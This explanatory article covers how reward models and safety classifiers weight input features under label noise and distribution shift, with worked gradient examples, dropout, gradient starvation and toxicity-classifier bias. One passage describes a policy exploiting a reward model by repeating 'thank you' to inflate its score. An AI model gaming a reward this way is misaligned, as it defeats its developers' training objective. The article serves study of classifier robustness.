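# How reward models and safety classifiers weigh input features under label noise and distribution shift

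## Feature weights, labels and distribution shift

Reward models and safety classifiers are machine-learning models that judge text. A reward model scores the quality of an answer, and developers use the score to train a language model. A safety classifier classifies a request, an answer or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. Developers train both on examples labelled by people or other models, and training gives weight to whatever separates the good examples from the bad. Often that is the quality the developers had in mind, but it can also be the length of an answer or a single alarming word that happened to correlate with the labels, while a rare but informative feature gets almost no weight. A model weighted this way may do well on text that resembles its training examples and badly on other text, and errors in the labels can make this worse.

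### What the models take in and put out

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The prompt might be a question about the benefits of exercise, and the answer might be "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress", a sample from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). A score of 1.7 for this answer is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Lambert (2025) describes two main uses for these scores in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers can score several answers and keep the best, or they can use the score as the reward in further training, which makes a language model (the policy) more likely to write high-scoring answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a typical small reward model in *When Distance Distracts* by adding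 a scoring layer to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and training it on 80,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

Qwen3Guard is a guard model, which is a safety classifier built from a language model. According to Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, the main version reads a safety policy and a conversation, then writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names a category such as violence. Operators can use it to screen requests before the language model answers, or to screen the answers. Qwen also used its verdicts as a reward signal in training, so a safety classifier can also serve as a reward model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a newer classifier that reads only the user's request.

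### Core, spurious and nuisance features

A feature is any measurable property of an input. Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. Hired testers wrote most of the harmful requests and often opened them with "could you kindly". Ordinary users wrote most of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With "could you kindly" | 400 | 100 |
| Without it | 100 | 400 |
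| Names a certain rare chemical | 10 | 0 |

The ten requests in the last row are also counted in the rows above, eight with the polite phrase and two without. The chemical has hardly any use outside a nerve agent, so its name bears on the correct label and is a core feature. The polite phrase is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in these data but does not determine it, and that link would break as soon as polite people began sending harmless requests. Whether a request has an even number of letters is a nuisance feature. It has no relation to harm, though in any finite sample it will correlate slightly with the label by chance. A feature's type depends partly on how the data were produced. If the same people had written both halves in the same manner, the polite phrase would have been a nuisance feature too.

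### The logistic loss and the change of one weight

The simplest classifier is linear. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), it multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

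In one example, a classifier of film reviews gives each positive word a weight of 2.5 and each negative word a weight of −5, and it also uses four other features. The weighted sum for a lukewarm review is 0.833, which corresponds to a 70 per cent probability that the review is favourable.

Training searches for weights that make the given labels probable. With $y=1$ for a harmful request and $y=0$ for a harmless one, the logistic loss of an example is

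$$\ell = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The slope of this loss in one weight has three factors. The loss changes with $p$ at the rate $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$, $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and $z$ changes with $w_j$ at the rate $x_j$. The term $p(1-p)$ cancels, which leaves $(p-y)x_j$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a small step $\eta$ against the slope, so that over all examples $i$

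$$\Delta w_j = \eta \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

The residual is the difference $y_i - p_i$ between the label and the predicted probability.

An example in which a feature is absent ($x_{ij}=0$) does not change that feature's weight. If the invented classifier starts with all weights at zero, every $p$ is 0.5. The sum for the polite phrase is then 400 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 150, and the sum for the chemical is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The first step therefore moves the phrase's weight thirty times as far as the chemical's, although the phrase predicts the wrong label in one case out of five and the chemical never does. An ordinary penalty on large weights affects such rare features most, a problem that *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) addresses.

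Examples that the model already fits also contribute little, because their residuals are small. Suppose training has fitted the phrase and the constant as well as it can, so that the model gives 0.8 to requests with the phrase and 0.2 to those without. The eight polite requests that name the chemical now have residuals of 0.2 each and the two blunt ones 0.8 each, so the two groups contribute equally and the total is 3.2, down from 5. The spurious feature has removed part of the error that would have increased the core feature's weight.

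A wrong label reverses the sign of the residual and pushes the weight in the wrong direction, and this push grows as the model improves. If the model gives a harmful request a 0.95 probability of being harmful but the request is labelled harmless, the residual is −0.95, enough to offset nineteen correctly labelled harmful requests with residuals of +0.05 each.

A classifier that used the polite phrase alone would be right on 800 of the 1,000 requests, but wrong on every blunt harmful request and every polite harmless one. Researchers therefore divide the examples into groups by label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In this example it is zero, while average accuracy is 80 per cent. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained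 image networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs where few of the blond people were men. As they widened the network, average error fell while worst-group error rose from about 26 per cent to over 60, even though they had given the small groups extra weight in training.

### From single texts to pairs of answers

Reward models seldom learn from labels on single answers. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores: it gives each answer a positive strength $s$ and sets the probability of preferring answer A to answer B at $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. As Lambert shows, writing $s=e^{r}$ and dividing through by $e^{r_A}$ turns the fraction into $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. A gap of one point between the scores then means a 73 per cent chance of preference, and a gap of three points 95 per cent. With $r_c$ for the score of the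 chosen answer and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

This is the logistic loss again, with the label fixed at 1. If each score is a weighted sum of features $h_j$, the constant cancels and

$$r_c - r_r = \sum_j w_j\,(h_{c,j}-h_{r,j}), \qquad \Delta w_j = \eta\sum_i (1-p_i)\,(h_{c,j}-h_{r,j})_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The inputs are now differences between features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences".

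What is true of absent features is also true of features that both answers share. If both answers in a pair are equally accurate, the pair doesn't change the weight on accuracy, however much the annotator cared about it. The choice of rejected answers therefore matters a good deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that when all of them are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about refusal and format but not subtle truthfulness.

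Xie and colleagues also found that, in the same formula, the size of the update to the final layer equals the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two answers' features. A correct program and a copy with one logical error have much closer features than a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request, so the pair of programs changes the weights less even when the model is just as wrong about it. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Dividing out the distance raised accuracy on reasoning by more than five points in some runs. The models had two and three billion parameters, so the gain at larger scale is unknown, but the formula for the final layer is exact at any size.

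### Where a deep network has weights

A linear classifier gives each input feature a weight that can be read directly. Reward models and guard models are deep networks, and in most of the network no single number gives the weight of a feature such as politeness. The usual reward model does apply explicit weights in its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the network's final internal activations. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes classifiers in the same way, as a feature extractor followed by a head that is typically one linear layer. Researchers also train probes, which are small and often linear classifiers, on the activations of an existing language model.

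These weights apply to features that the network has learned, and a human concept such as politeness may be spread over many of them. Correcting the weights can still be worthwhile. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reported large improvements on several benchmarks from retraining only the last layer on held-out data. Later work qualified the title's claim. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method could raise worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to spurious features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, pointed to one cause: a network can discard a core feature before the last layer, and retraining that layer cannot recover it.

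For the rest of the network, one can only measure reliance, meaning how much the score changes when a feature changes. Features are often correlated with each other, so a correlation between one feature and the score doesn't isolate that feature's effect. An answer full of technical terms, for example, may also be longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare counterfactual pairs, two texts that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. A language model first rewrites an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. Because both texts in the pair have been through the rewriter, its stylistic habits should largely cancel out. The method depends on the rewrites changing only the intended feature. In the paper's example for jargon, the plain sentence has nine words and the technical one fifteen, so length could account for part of any difference in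 score.

Developers can also put such pairs into the training data. For Qwen3Guard, Qwen paired the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with the safe "How to make a cake". The two prompts push the weight on "make" in opposite directions, so their contributions roughly cancel. The update therefore mainly changes the weights on "bomb" and "cake", which is right for this pair but would be unhelpful for a question about bath bombs.

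### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise means errors in the training labels, and its effect depends on which examples are mislabelled. The mildest errors are random flips, as when an annotator presses the wrong key in one case out of twenty, regardless of the text. In the invented data, such flips shrink the initial gradient for every weight by a tenth on average, from 150 to 135 for the phrase and from 5 to 4.5 for the chemical. The effect on a rare feature can differ from this average because it depends on so few labels. There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten chemical requests is mislabelled.

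Other errors depend on the example. Annotators who have never heard of the chemical will label some of those requests harmless, and if they miss five of the ten, the first pull on its weight is zero. The pull on the phrase's weight barely changes, falling from 150 to 146 if four of the five missed requests contain it. This seems to me the most damaging combination in practice, because signs only an expert would recognise tend to be both rare and hard to label.

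Label errors can also be systematic. Annotators may share a rule of thumb that any mention of weapons is harmful, even in history homework. The model then learns this rule as if it were correct. Adding more data labeled the same way does not help, and a test set labeled by the same annotators will not reveal the problem.

Qwen had several of its models vote on the labels of unlabelled texts, and the resulting labels reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) above 0.9 against human labels. Qwen acknowledged that some noise remained, and it used models trained on one half of the data to correct the labels of the other half. Voting removes mistakes that the models make independently but not those they share, and models from one family may share many.

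### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. In the simplest case, the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. If the four groups of requests in the invented data became equally common, the accuracy of the classifier that uses only the polite phrase would drop from 80 to 50 per cent. At a help desk where nine in ten requests are polite and harmless, it would block at least nine in ten requests. Worst-group accuracy is useful here because average accuracy cannot fall below it, whatever the mixture of groups, as long as the kinds of text within each group stay the same.

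The proportion of safe examples in the training data also matters. Qwen reports that doubling it made its classifier more permissive on borderline cases. This is consistent with the residuals, since extra examples with label 0 pull the predicted probability of harm down. But a few lines later, the same report describes the model trained on extra safe examples as the strict one, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

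New kinds of input are harder to reason about because the training data don't determine their weights. In a linear model, the weight for a chemical that no training example named stays at its initial value. A deep network represents the unfamiliar text as a mixture of features it already has, and the result may be good or bad. For example, Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages, but the thirteen most common make up over 94 per cent of its training data. For most of the others, the classifier depends heavily on what carries over from the underlying language model.

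The remaining kind of shift arises only when a model's score is used as a training objective. A policy in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the inputs drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 points for each "thank you", because courteous answers did slightly better in the comparisons, and 2 points for getting the facts right. No answer in the training pairs contained more than one "thank you", so the weight did no visible harm there. But a policy can write thirty of them and gain 6 points. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and the resulting failure over-optimization. In the other two kinds of shift, the harm from an error depends on how common the relevant inputs happen to be. Here, training makes those inputs more common, and does so fastest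 where the error in the score is largest.

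## Fifty rare useful features among a thousand useless ones

In the invented data, the name of the rare chemical was a perfect sign of harm, but only ten requests in 1,000 contained it. Wager and colleagues simulated a harder version of this problem. Each of their examples has 1,050 features, 50 of which carry information about the label. These 50 come in five groups of ten, and the features in a group are active together in 4 per cent of examples and zero in the rest. The other 1,000 are nuisance features, random numbers that differ in every example. There are only 75 training examples, so each useful feature is active in three of them, and in 60 no useful feature is active.

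Wager and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these data in two ways. One used an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small by adding the sum of their squares to the loss. The other used dropout, which randomly deletes features during training. The table gives the average accuracy on new examples over 100 runs. The last column follows from the rule that generated the labels. That rule is partly random, so even an ideal classifier makes mistakes.

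| Test examples | L2 penalty | Dropout | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful features active | 66% | 73% | about 87% |
| All | 53% | 55% | about 57% |

Four in five test examples contain no useful feature, so no classifier can do better than chance on them. A seven-point difference in the first row therefore shrinks to two points in the second, and a developer who looked only at average accuracy would hardly notice it.

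### What an L2 penalty does to a rare feature

A single feature is enough to show the effect. Let it be either present or absent, let it occur only in harmful examples, and let $n$ training examples contain it. With a penalty of $w^2/2$, training minimises

$$n\log(1+e^{-w}) + \frac{w^2}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{n}{1+e^{w}} = n(1-p)$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the penalty, and the right-hand side is the total residual on the $n$ examples. They are equal at a weight of about 0.88 when $n=3$ and about 3.13 when $n=75$. The model then gives a request with the feature a 71 per cent probability of harm when $n=3$ and 96 per cent when $n=75$, although the feature was right every time in both cases.

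If half of all requests are harmful, a meaningless word that occurs in three requests has a one-in-eight chance of occurring only in harmful ones. Among 1,000 such words, about 125 would look like perfect signs of harm. A penalty that shrinks the weights of rare features protects against these coincidences, but it also shrinks those of useful ones, such as the chemical's name.

In the simulation, though, the L2 penalty does little to stop the nuisance features from fitting the labels. Any 75 of them can fit 75 labels exactly, because this requires solving 75 equations with 75 unknowns. If each example only has to be on the correct side of zero, 38 random features are enough slightly more than half the time, by a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

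With 1,000 features available, each weight can also be tiny. Weights of about 0.02 are enough to move every training example's score two points towards its label, for a total penalty of about 0.16. A single rare present-or-absent feature would need a weight of 2 to do the same for three examples, at a penalty of 2.

The rare features are at less of a disadvantage in the simulation than this comparison suggests. Wager and colleagues gave them large values when active, about 3.5 on average, so that every feature had the same average squared value, and the ten features in a group move the score together. Even so, by the same rough calculation, moving one example's score by two points through the nuisance features incurs less than half the penalty of doing so through the useful ones. On new examples, the nuisance weights add only noise to the score.

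### Dropout as a penalty

Dropout deletes each feature with probability $\delta$ and divides the remaining ones by $1-\delta$, which keeps the average score $z$ the same. One can write the logistic loss as $A(z)-yz$, where $A(z)=\log(1+e^z)$. Let $\tilde z$ be the score after random deletion. Since $\tilde z$ averages to $z$, the term $yz$ does not change on average, and the whole effect of dropout is to add $\mathbb{E}[A(\tilde z)]-A(z)$ to the loss. This quantity is positive because $A$ curves upwards, and it does not involve the label. A second-order approximation gives

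$$\mathbb{E}[A(\tilde z)]-A(z)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,A''(z)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z)$$

The second derivative $A''(z)$ is $p(1-p)$. Each feature contributes $x_j^2w_j^2\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ to the variance, so over all examples the penalty is

$$R(w)=\frac12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

An L2 penalty multiplies every $w_j^2$ by the same constant. The dropout penalty multiplies it by $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)x_{ij}^2$, which differs between features. Examples without the feature add nothing to this sum, and examples about which the model is nearly certain add almost nothing. In the single-feature problem above, the loss and the dropout penalty are both proportional to $n$, the number of examples that contain the feature, so the best weight no longer depends on whether $n$ is 3 or 75. This also applies to a meaningless word that happened to occur in three harmful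 requests, so dropout gives up much of the L2 penalty's protection against coincidences.

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains the result in the simulation. Rarity alone does not, because Wager and colleagues had scaled the features to have equal average squares. If the model reaches scores of 2 or −2 wherever useful features are active and predicts 0.5 elsewhere, the multiplier is about 8 for a useful feature and about 17 for a nuisance feature. Wager and colleagues note in a footnote that dropout favours a rare feature only if it works together with other features to produce confident predictions whenever it is active. The features in the groups of ten do this. A rare feature that raises the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.5 gets no such advantage, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5.

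On six real text-classification tasks, dropout was 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the L2 penalty. Because dropout's penalty does not use labels, Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled texts, which improved accuracy further on five of the six tasks and lowered it on one. These gains are small, but they are averages over all test texts, and in the simulation most of the difference did not show up in such averages.

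### Separate step sizes for each feature

AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer introduced in 2011, helps rare features in another way. It leaves the loss alone and changes the size of the steps. If $g_{j,t}$ is the slope of the loss in weight $j$ at step $t$, the update is

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j-\eta\,\frac{g_{j,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t} g_{j,s}^2}}$$

AdaGrad takes smaller steps on weights that have already received many large gradients. If every gradient has the same size, the $k$-th example that contains a feature moves its weight by $\eta/\sqrt{k}$. A rare feature's weight then moves 2.3$\eta$ in total over three examples, and a common feature's weight moves 15.9$\eta$ over 75. The common feature's weight moves seven times as far as the rare one's, compared with 25 times as far under a fixed step size.

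Wager and colleagues found that dropout and AdaGrad are closely related. An L2 penalty on the size of each step gives ordinary gradient descent, and replacing that penalty with the dropout penalty gives an algorithm much like AdaGrad. Unlike dropout, AdaGrad doesn't change which weights are best, only how fast training reaches them. Logistic loss with an L2 penalty has a single minimum, so with enough training both AdaGrad and plain gradient descent would give the rare feature a weight of 0.88. The choice between them matters when training stops early or when many sets of weights fit the data equally well. At least one of these conditions usually holds for large networks, and often both do.

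### Frequent features that use up the residual

Besides having few examples, a rare feature can get too little weight because another feature already explains the examples it occurs in, as the polite phrase partly did for the chemical's name. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, called this problem weight undertraining. A few highly indicative features fit the training data so well that the weights of many weaker ones stay too small, and the model then does badly on texts where the strong features are missing. Their remedy was feature bagging, which trains separate models on different subsets of the features and combines them. A model trained without the strong feature has to use the weaker ones to fit the labels.

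Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the same effect gradient starvation and put a number on it. In their setting, feature A occurs in every example of one class and feature B in a fraction $\lambda$ of them, and neither occurs in the other class. Both are therefore perfectly reliable signs of the class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For an input that contains B alone, the network's probability is then at most

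$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\lambda}}$$

The proof compares how fast the network's responses to the two features grow. Each example with B also contains A, so it strengthens both responses equally. The examples with A alone strengthen only the response to A, and their residuals are larger because B does not help to fit them. The response to A therefore grows at least $1/\lambda$ times as fast as the response to B. If training continues until the network is 99.99 per cent confident and B occurs in a tenth of the class, the network's confidence on an example with B alone is at most 72 per cent. If B occurs in 4 per cent of the class, the frequency in the simulation by Wager and colleagues, the limit is 59 per cent. The theorem assumes a small network and two classes that activate separate parts of it from the start, so the exact figures will not apply to a guard model.

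Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried an extreme case with photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened all the dog pictures, darkened all the cat pictures, and trained a standard network on the results. The network classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2 per cent of unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing. Every training picture still showed the animal's shape, but brightness alone was enough to separate the classes.

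Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a more general definition. Each feature $i$ has a strength $s_i$ in the data, and the fully trained network has a response $z_i^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Making one of two features stronger in the training data lowers the trained network's response to the other. This has been proved for features that are linked in training and differ in strength, assuming the network is so wide that it behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters.

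A small experiment in the same paper shows the limits of the methods described above. A network trained on points in a plane that only a curved boundary could separate used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap along the horizontal axis, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training longer, adding dropout or using Adam, a widely used successor of AdaGrad, did not change this. Both coordinates are present in every example, so a method that compensates for rarity has nothing to correct.

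Their own method, spectral decoupling, penalises the square of the network's output instead of its weights. This discourages very confident outputs, so the strong feature's contribution stops growing and the weaker feature can still develop. They tested it on handwritten digits, coloured so that colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. Standard training reached 23.7 per cent test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned to use colour, and when given colour alone it was as wrong as the standard network. But it was less confident in those predictions, so the digit's shape could outweigh its colour.

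On the hair-colour task that Sagawa and colleagues also used, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40 to 83 per cent and lowered average accuracy by three points. These results benefited from tuning that a developer cannot do without knowing which correlation will break. For the digits, the authors tuned the method on the test environment, as they did for the rival methods, and for hair colour they used a variant with four separately tuned settings.

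Starvation can also be useful if the strong feature remains reliable in use. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that once a network has fitted the data with that feature, it has little residual error left from which to learn accidental patterns. The simulation with 1,050 features had no such strong feature, so the model could use the nuisance features to fit the labels of 60 examples.

### Rare words in language models

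Rarity occurs on a much larger scale in language models. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and a few tokens are very common while tens of thousands are rare. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. The loss on the rarest groups hardly fell with plain gradient descent on small batches, but it fell in all ten groups with Adam.

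A simplified calculation in the paper explains why. Give each token $k$ its own weight and its own loss $w_k^2/2$, and let the total loss be the average of these, weighted by the tokens' frequencies $\pi_k$. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ then gives

$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

The most common token limits the step size, because steps much larger than $1/\pi_1$ make its weight unstable. At $\alpha=1/\pi_1$, the common token reaches its optimum in one step, while a token a thousand times rarer still has 37 per cent of its initial error after 1,000 steps. Adam divides each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so a token's frequency largely cancels out. Kunstner and colleagues got similar behaviour from a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient. They also improved plain gradient descent by giving rare tokens more weight in the loss,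 which supports their explanation. They do not claim that frequency is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

Adam can fit rare classes faster even when there is nothing useful to learn. Kunstner and colleagues also trained a linear model on random inputs with unrelated labels. The model had enough parameters to memorise the labels, and Adam again reduced the loss on rare classes much faster than gradient descent. All these results concern training loss, so they don't show that Adam finds useful rare features. Fitting rare cases faster includes memorising rare coincidences faster, which is the same trade-off as with dropout.

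The results also concern rare outputs, while a safety classifier has only a few possible outputs and its rare signs are in the input. According to the paper, a minority class of 1 per cent can have only a limited effect on the average loss when there are two classes, so Adam's large overall advantage in language modelling may not appear. Adam's separate step sizes should still help train the weights attached to a rare input token, but these experiments did not measure that.

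### Modelling the text instead of the label

All the methods so far are discriminative. They train a model to predict the label from the features, and they update every weight using the same residual. A generative classifier instead models the distribution of features in each class, then compares how probable a new example is under each one. The simplest is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class and adds up the log ratios of each feature's frequency in one class to its frequency in the other.

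For the invented requests, this means counting how many harmful and harmless requests contain each feature. The polite phrase occurs in 400 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so its presence multiplies the odds of harm by four and its absence divides them by four. The chemical occurs in ten harmful requests and no harmless ones. After the usual step of adding one to each count, its presence multiplies the odds by eleven. The rare feature therefore has a larger effect than the common one, whereas the first step of gradient descent moved the phrase's weight thirty times as far as the chemical's. A request that names the chemical but lacks the polite phrase gets odds of 11 to 4, or a 73 per cent probability of harm.

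Naive Bayes estimates each feature's ratio separately, so no feature can starve another. This also causes its main weakness, double counting. If a developer recorded "could", "you" and "kindly" as three features that always occur together, the absence of the phrase would count three times and divide the odds by 64. The model would then give the blunt request that names the chemical only a 15 per cent probability of harm. In logistic regression, once one of the three words has explained the labels, no residual is left for the others, which prevents double counting but also causes starvation.

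In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan found that naive Bayes approaches its final error rate with fewer examples, while logistic regression tends to have the lower final error, as Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025) summarise in *Discriminative classification with generative features*. Naive Bayes should therefore do better on small samples and logistic regression on large ones, but in some of the simulations by Terner and colleagues, naive Bayes seemed to keep its advantage even on large samples. They also combined the two methods by computing the naive Bayes ratios and then learning a weight for each with logistic regression. This hybrid had the lowest error in those simulations once the training set was large. It can correct for double counting, but its second stage again learns from a shared residual.

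Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, revived the generative approach with modern networks. For text, they trained a language model with a label token at the start of every document. To classify a new text, the model computes the text's probability after each label, and the classifier picks the label that makes the text most probable. Since the model must predict every word, fitting one telltale phrase does not bring the loss close to zero. For images, they did the same with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures.

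They compared this approach with standard training and with three methods that rebalance or reweight the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted accuracy" is worst-group accuracy, accuracy on data from a new source, or, for satellite images, worst-group accuracy on data from a new source.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy: standard | Ordinary accuracy: generative | Shifted accuracy: standard | Shifted accuracy: best of the three | Shifted accuracy: generative |
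|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers came first on shifted data in all five tasks, but their margins varied greatly. On hair colour, they beat the best alternative by half a point. On toxic comments, the only text task and the closest to a safety classifier's work, they beat the best alternative by three points but lost more than ten points in ordinary accuracy. An operator screening millions of mostly ordinary messages might well reject that trade-off.

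The text task gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Li and colleagues trained the same network three times, changing only the objective. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7 per cent when the network predicted the label from the text. It was 35.4 per cent when the network also learned to predict the text without knowing the label, so learning to model text in general did not help. Predicting the text given the label raised it to 61.4 per cent. They also measured gradient sizes during training. In the discriminative model, the gradient from examples that fit the spurious correlation soon vanished, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts. In the generative model, it stayed about as large as the gradient from the other examples.

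### When the generative advantage fails

Li and colleagues then used artificial data to look for the limits of this advantage. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the core feature is $y$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious feature agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, and about a thousand further features are pure noise. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. With $\sigma=0.15$, the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression needed thousands of examples before its weight on that feature faded.

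The formula for the generative method explains this. When features are independent within each class, a feature's weight is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature that is $2/0.15^2$, or about 89. If the spurious feature is either 1 or −1, its class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, which gives a weight of about 4.4. The core feature gets about twenty times the weight because it varies much less within each class.

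When Li and colleagues raised $\sigma$ to 0.6, the advantage reversed, and logistic regression did better on both ordinary and shifted data. The generative method's core weight falls to $2/0.6^2$, or about 5.6, while its spurious weight stays at 4.4. With unlimited data, it would correctly classify only about 63 per cent of the examples in which the spurious feature points the wrong way, compared with about 84 per cent for logistic regression. Logistic regression would give the spurious feature a weight of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, which is correct for a feature that is right nine times in ten. The generative method overstates this weight because it treats a two-valued feature as if it followed a bell curve.

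The amount of noise in the other features also matters. Li and colleagues varied it on training sets of 32 examples. When the noise features were large, logistic regression overfitted to them, and the generative method did better on both ordinary and shifted data. When they were small, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and the generative method did better on shifted data, as with hair colour and toxic comments.

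These experiments differ from the training of safety classifiers in two important ways. First, Li and colleagues trained all the models in their main comparison from scratch, whereas developers build guard models from language models pretrained on vast amounts of text. In one side test, a pretrained image classifier did better on hair colour than one trained from scratch but still did not match the generative trend. They did not run such a test on text. Second, the core feature in their artificial data is present in every example, whereas a sign like the chemical's name is absent from almost all harmful requests. A language model that has to predict every word of a request may devote very little of its training to the one word that matters.

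## Toxicity classifiers and the names of social groups

Classifiers used in comment moderation gave far too much weight to words that name a social group, the opposite of the error in the invented data, where the name of a rare chemical got too little. A toxicity classifier is a safety classifier that scores online comments between 0 and 1 for rudeness or abuse. The best-known example is the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

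### How a group's name became a sign of toxicity

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Jigsaw, traced the error to the training data. The team used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, each labelled toxic or non-toxic by human raters, and counted how often various identity terms occurred.

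| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |

In the team's test sample, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58 per cent of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), compared with 11 per cent of those containing "black". The odds of toxicity for comments containing "gay" would then be about thirteen times the odds for all comments.

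These labels may all have been correct. Some editors did use "gay" as an insult, and a classifier that gives the word a large weight fits their comments well. The weight causes harm when people use the word to describe themselves. The networks could use context, but they had few harmless examples to learn it from. By the same arithmetic, roughly 640 comments contained "gay", of which about 270 were harmless, and about 26 contained "transgender".

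### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. For each overused term, they added enough harmless text to bring the toxic share of examples containing it down to the dataset average. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. They assumed the article text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5 per cent were. Because each added passage has the label 0, it lowers the weights of the words it contains.

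To test the result, they wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They compared the original model with the balanced one and with a control model, whose training data had 4,620 random article passages added. They trained each model ten times.

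| | Original | Random additions | Balanced additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
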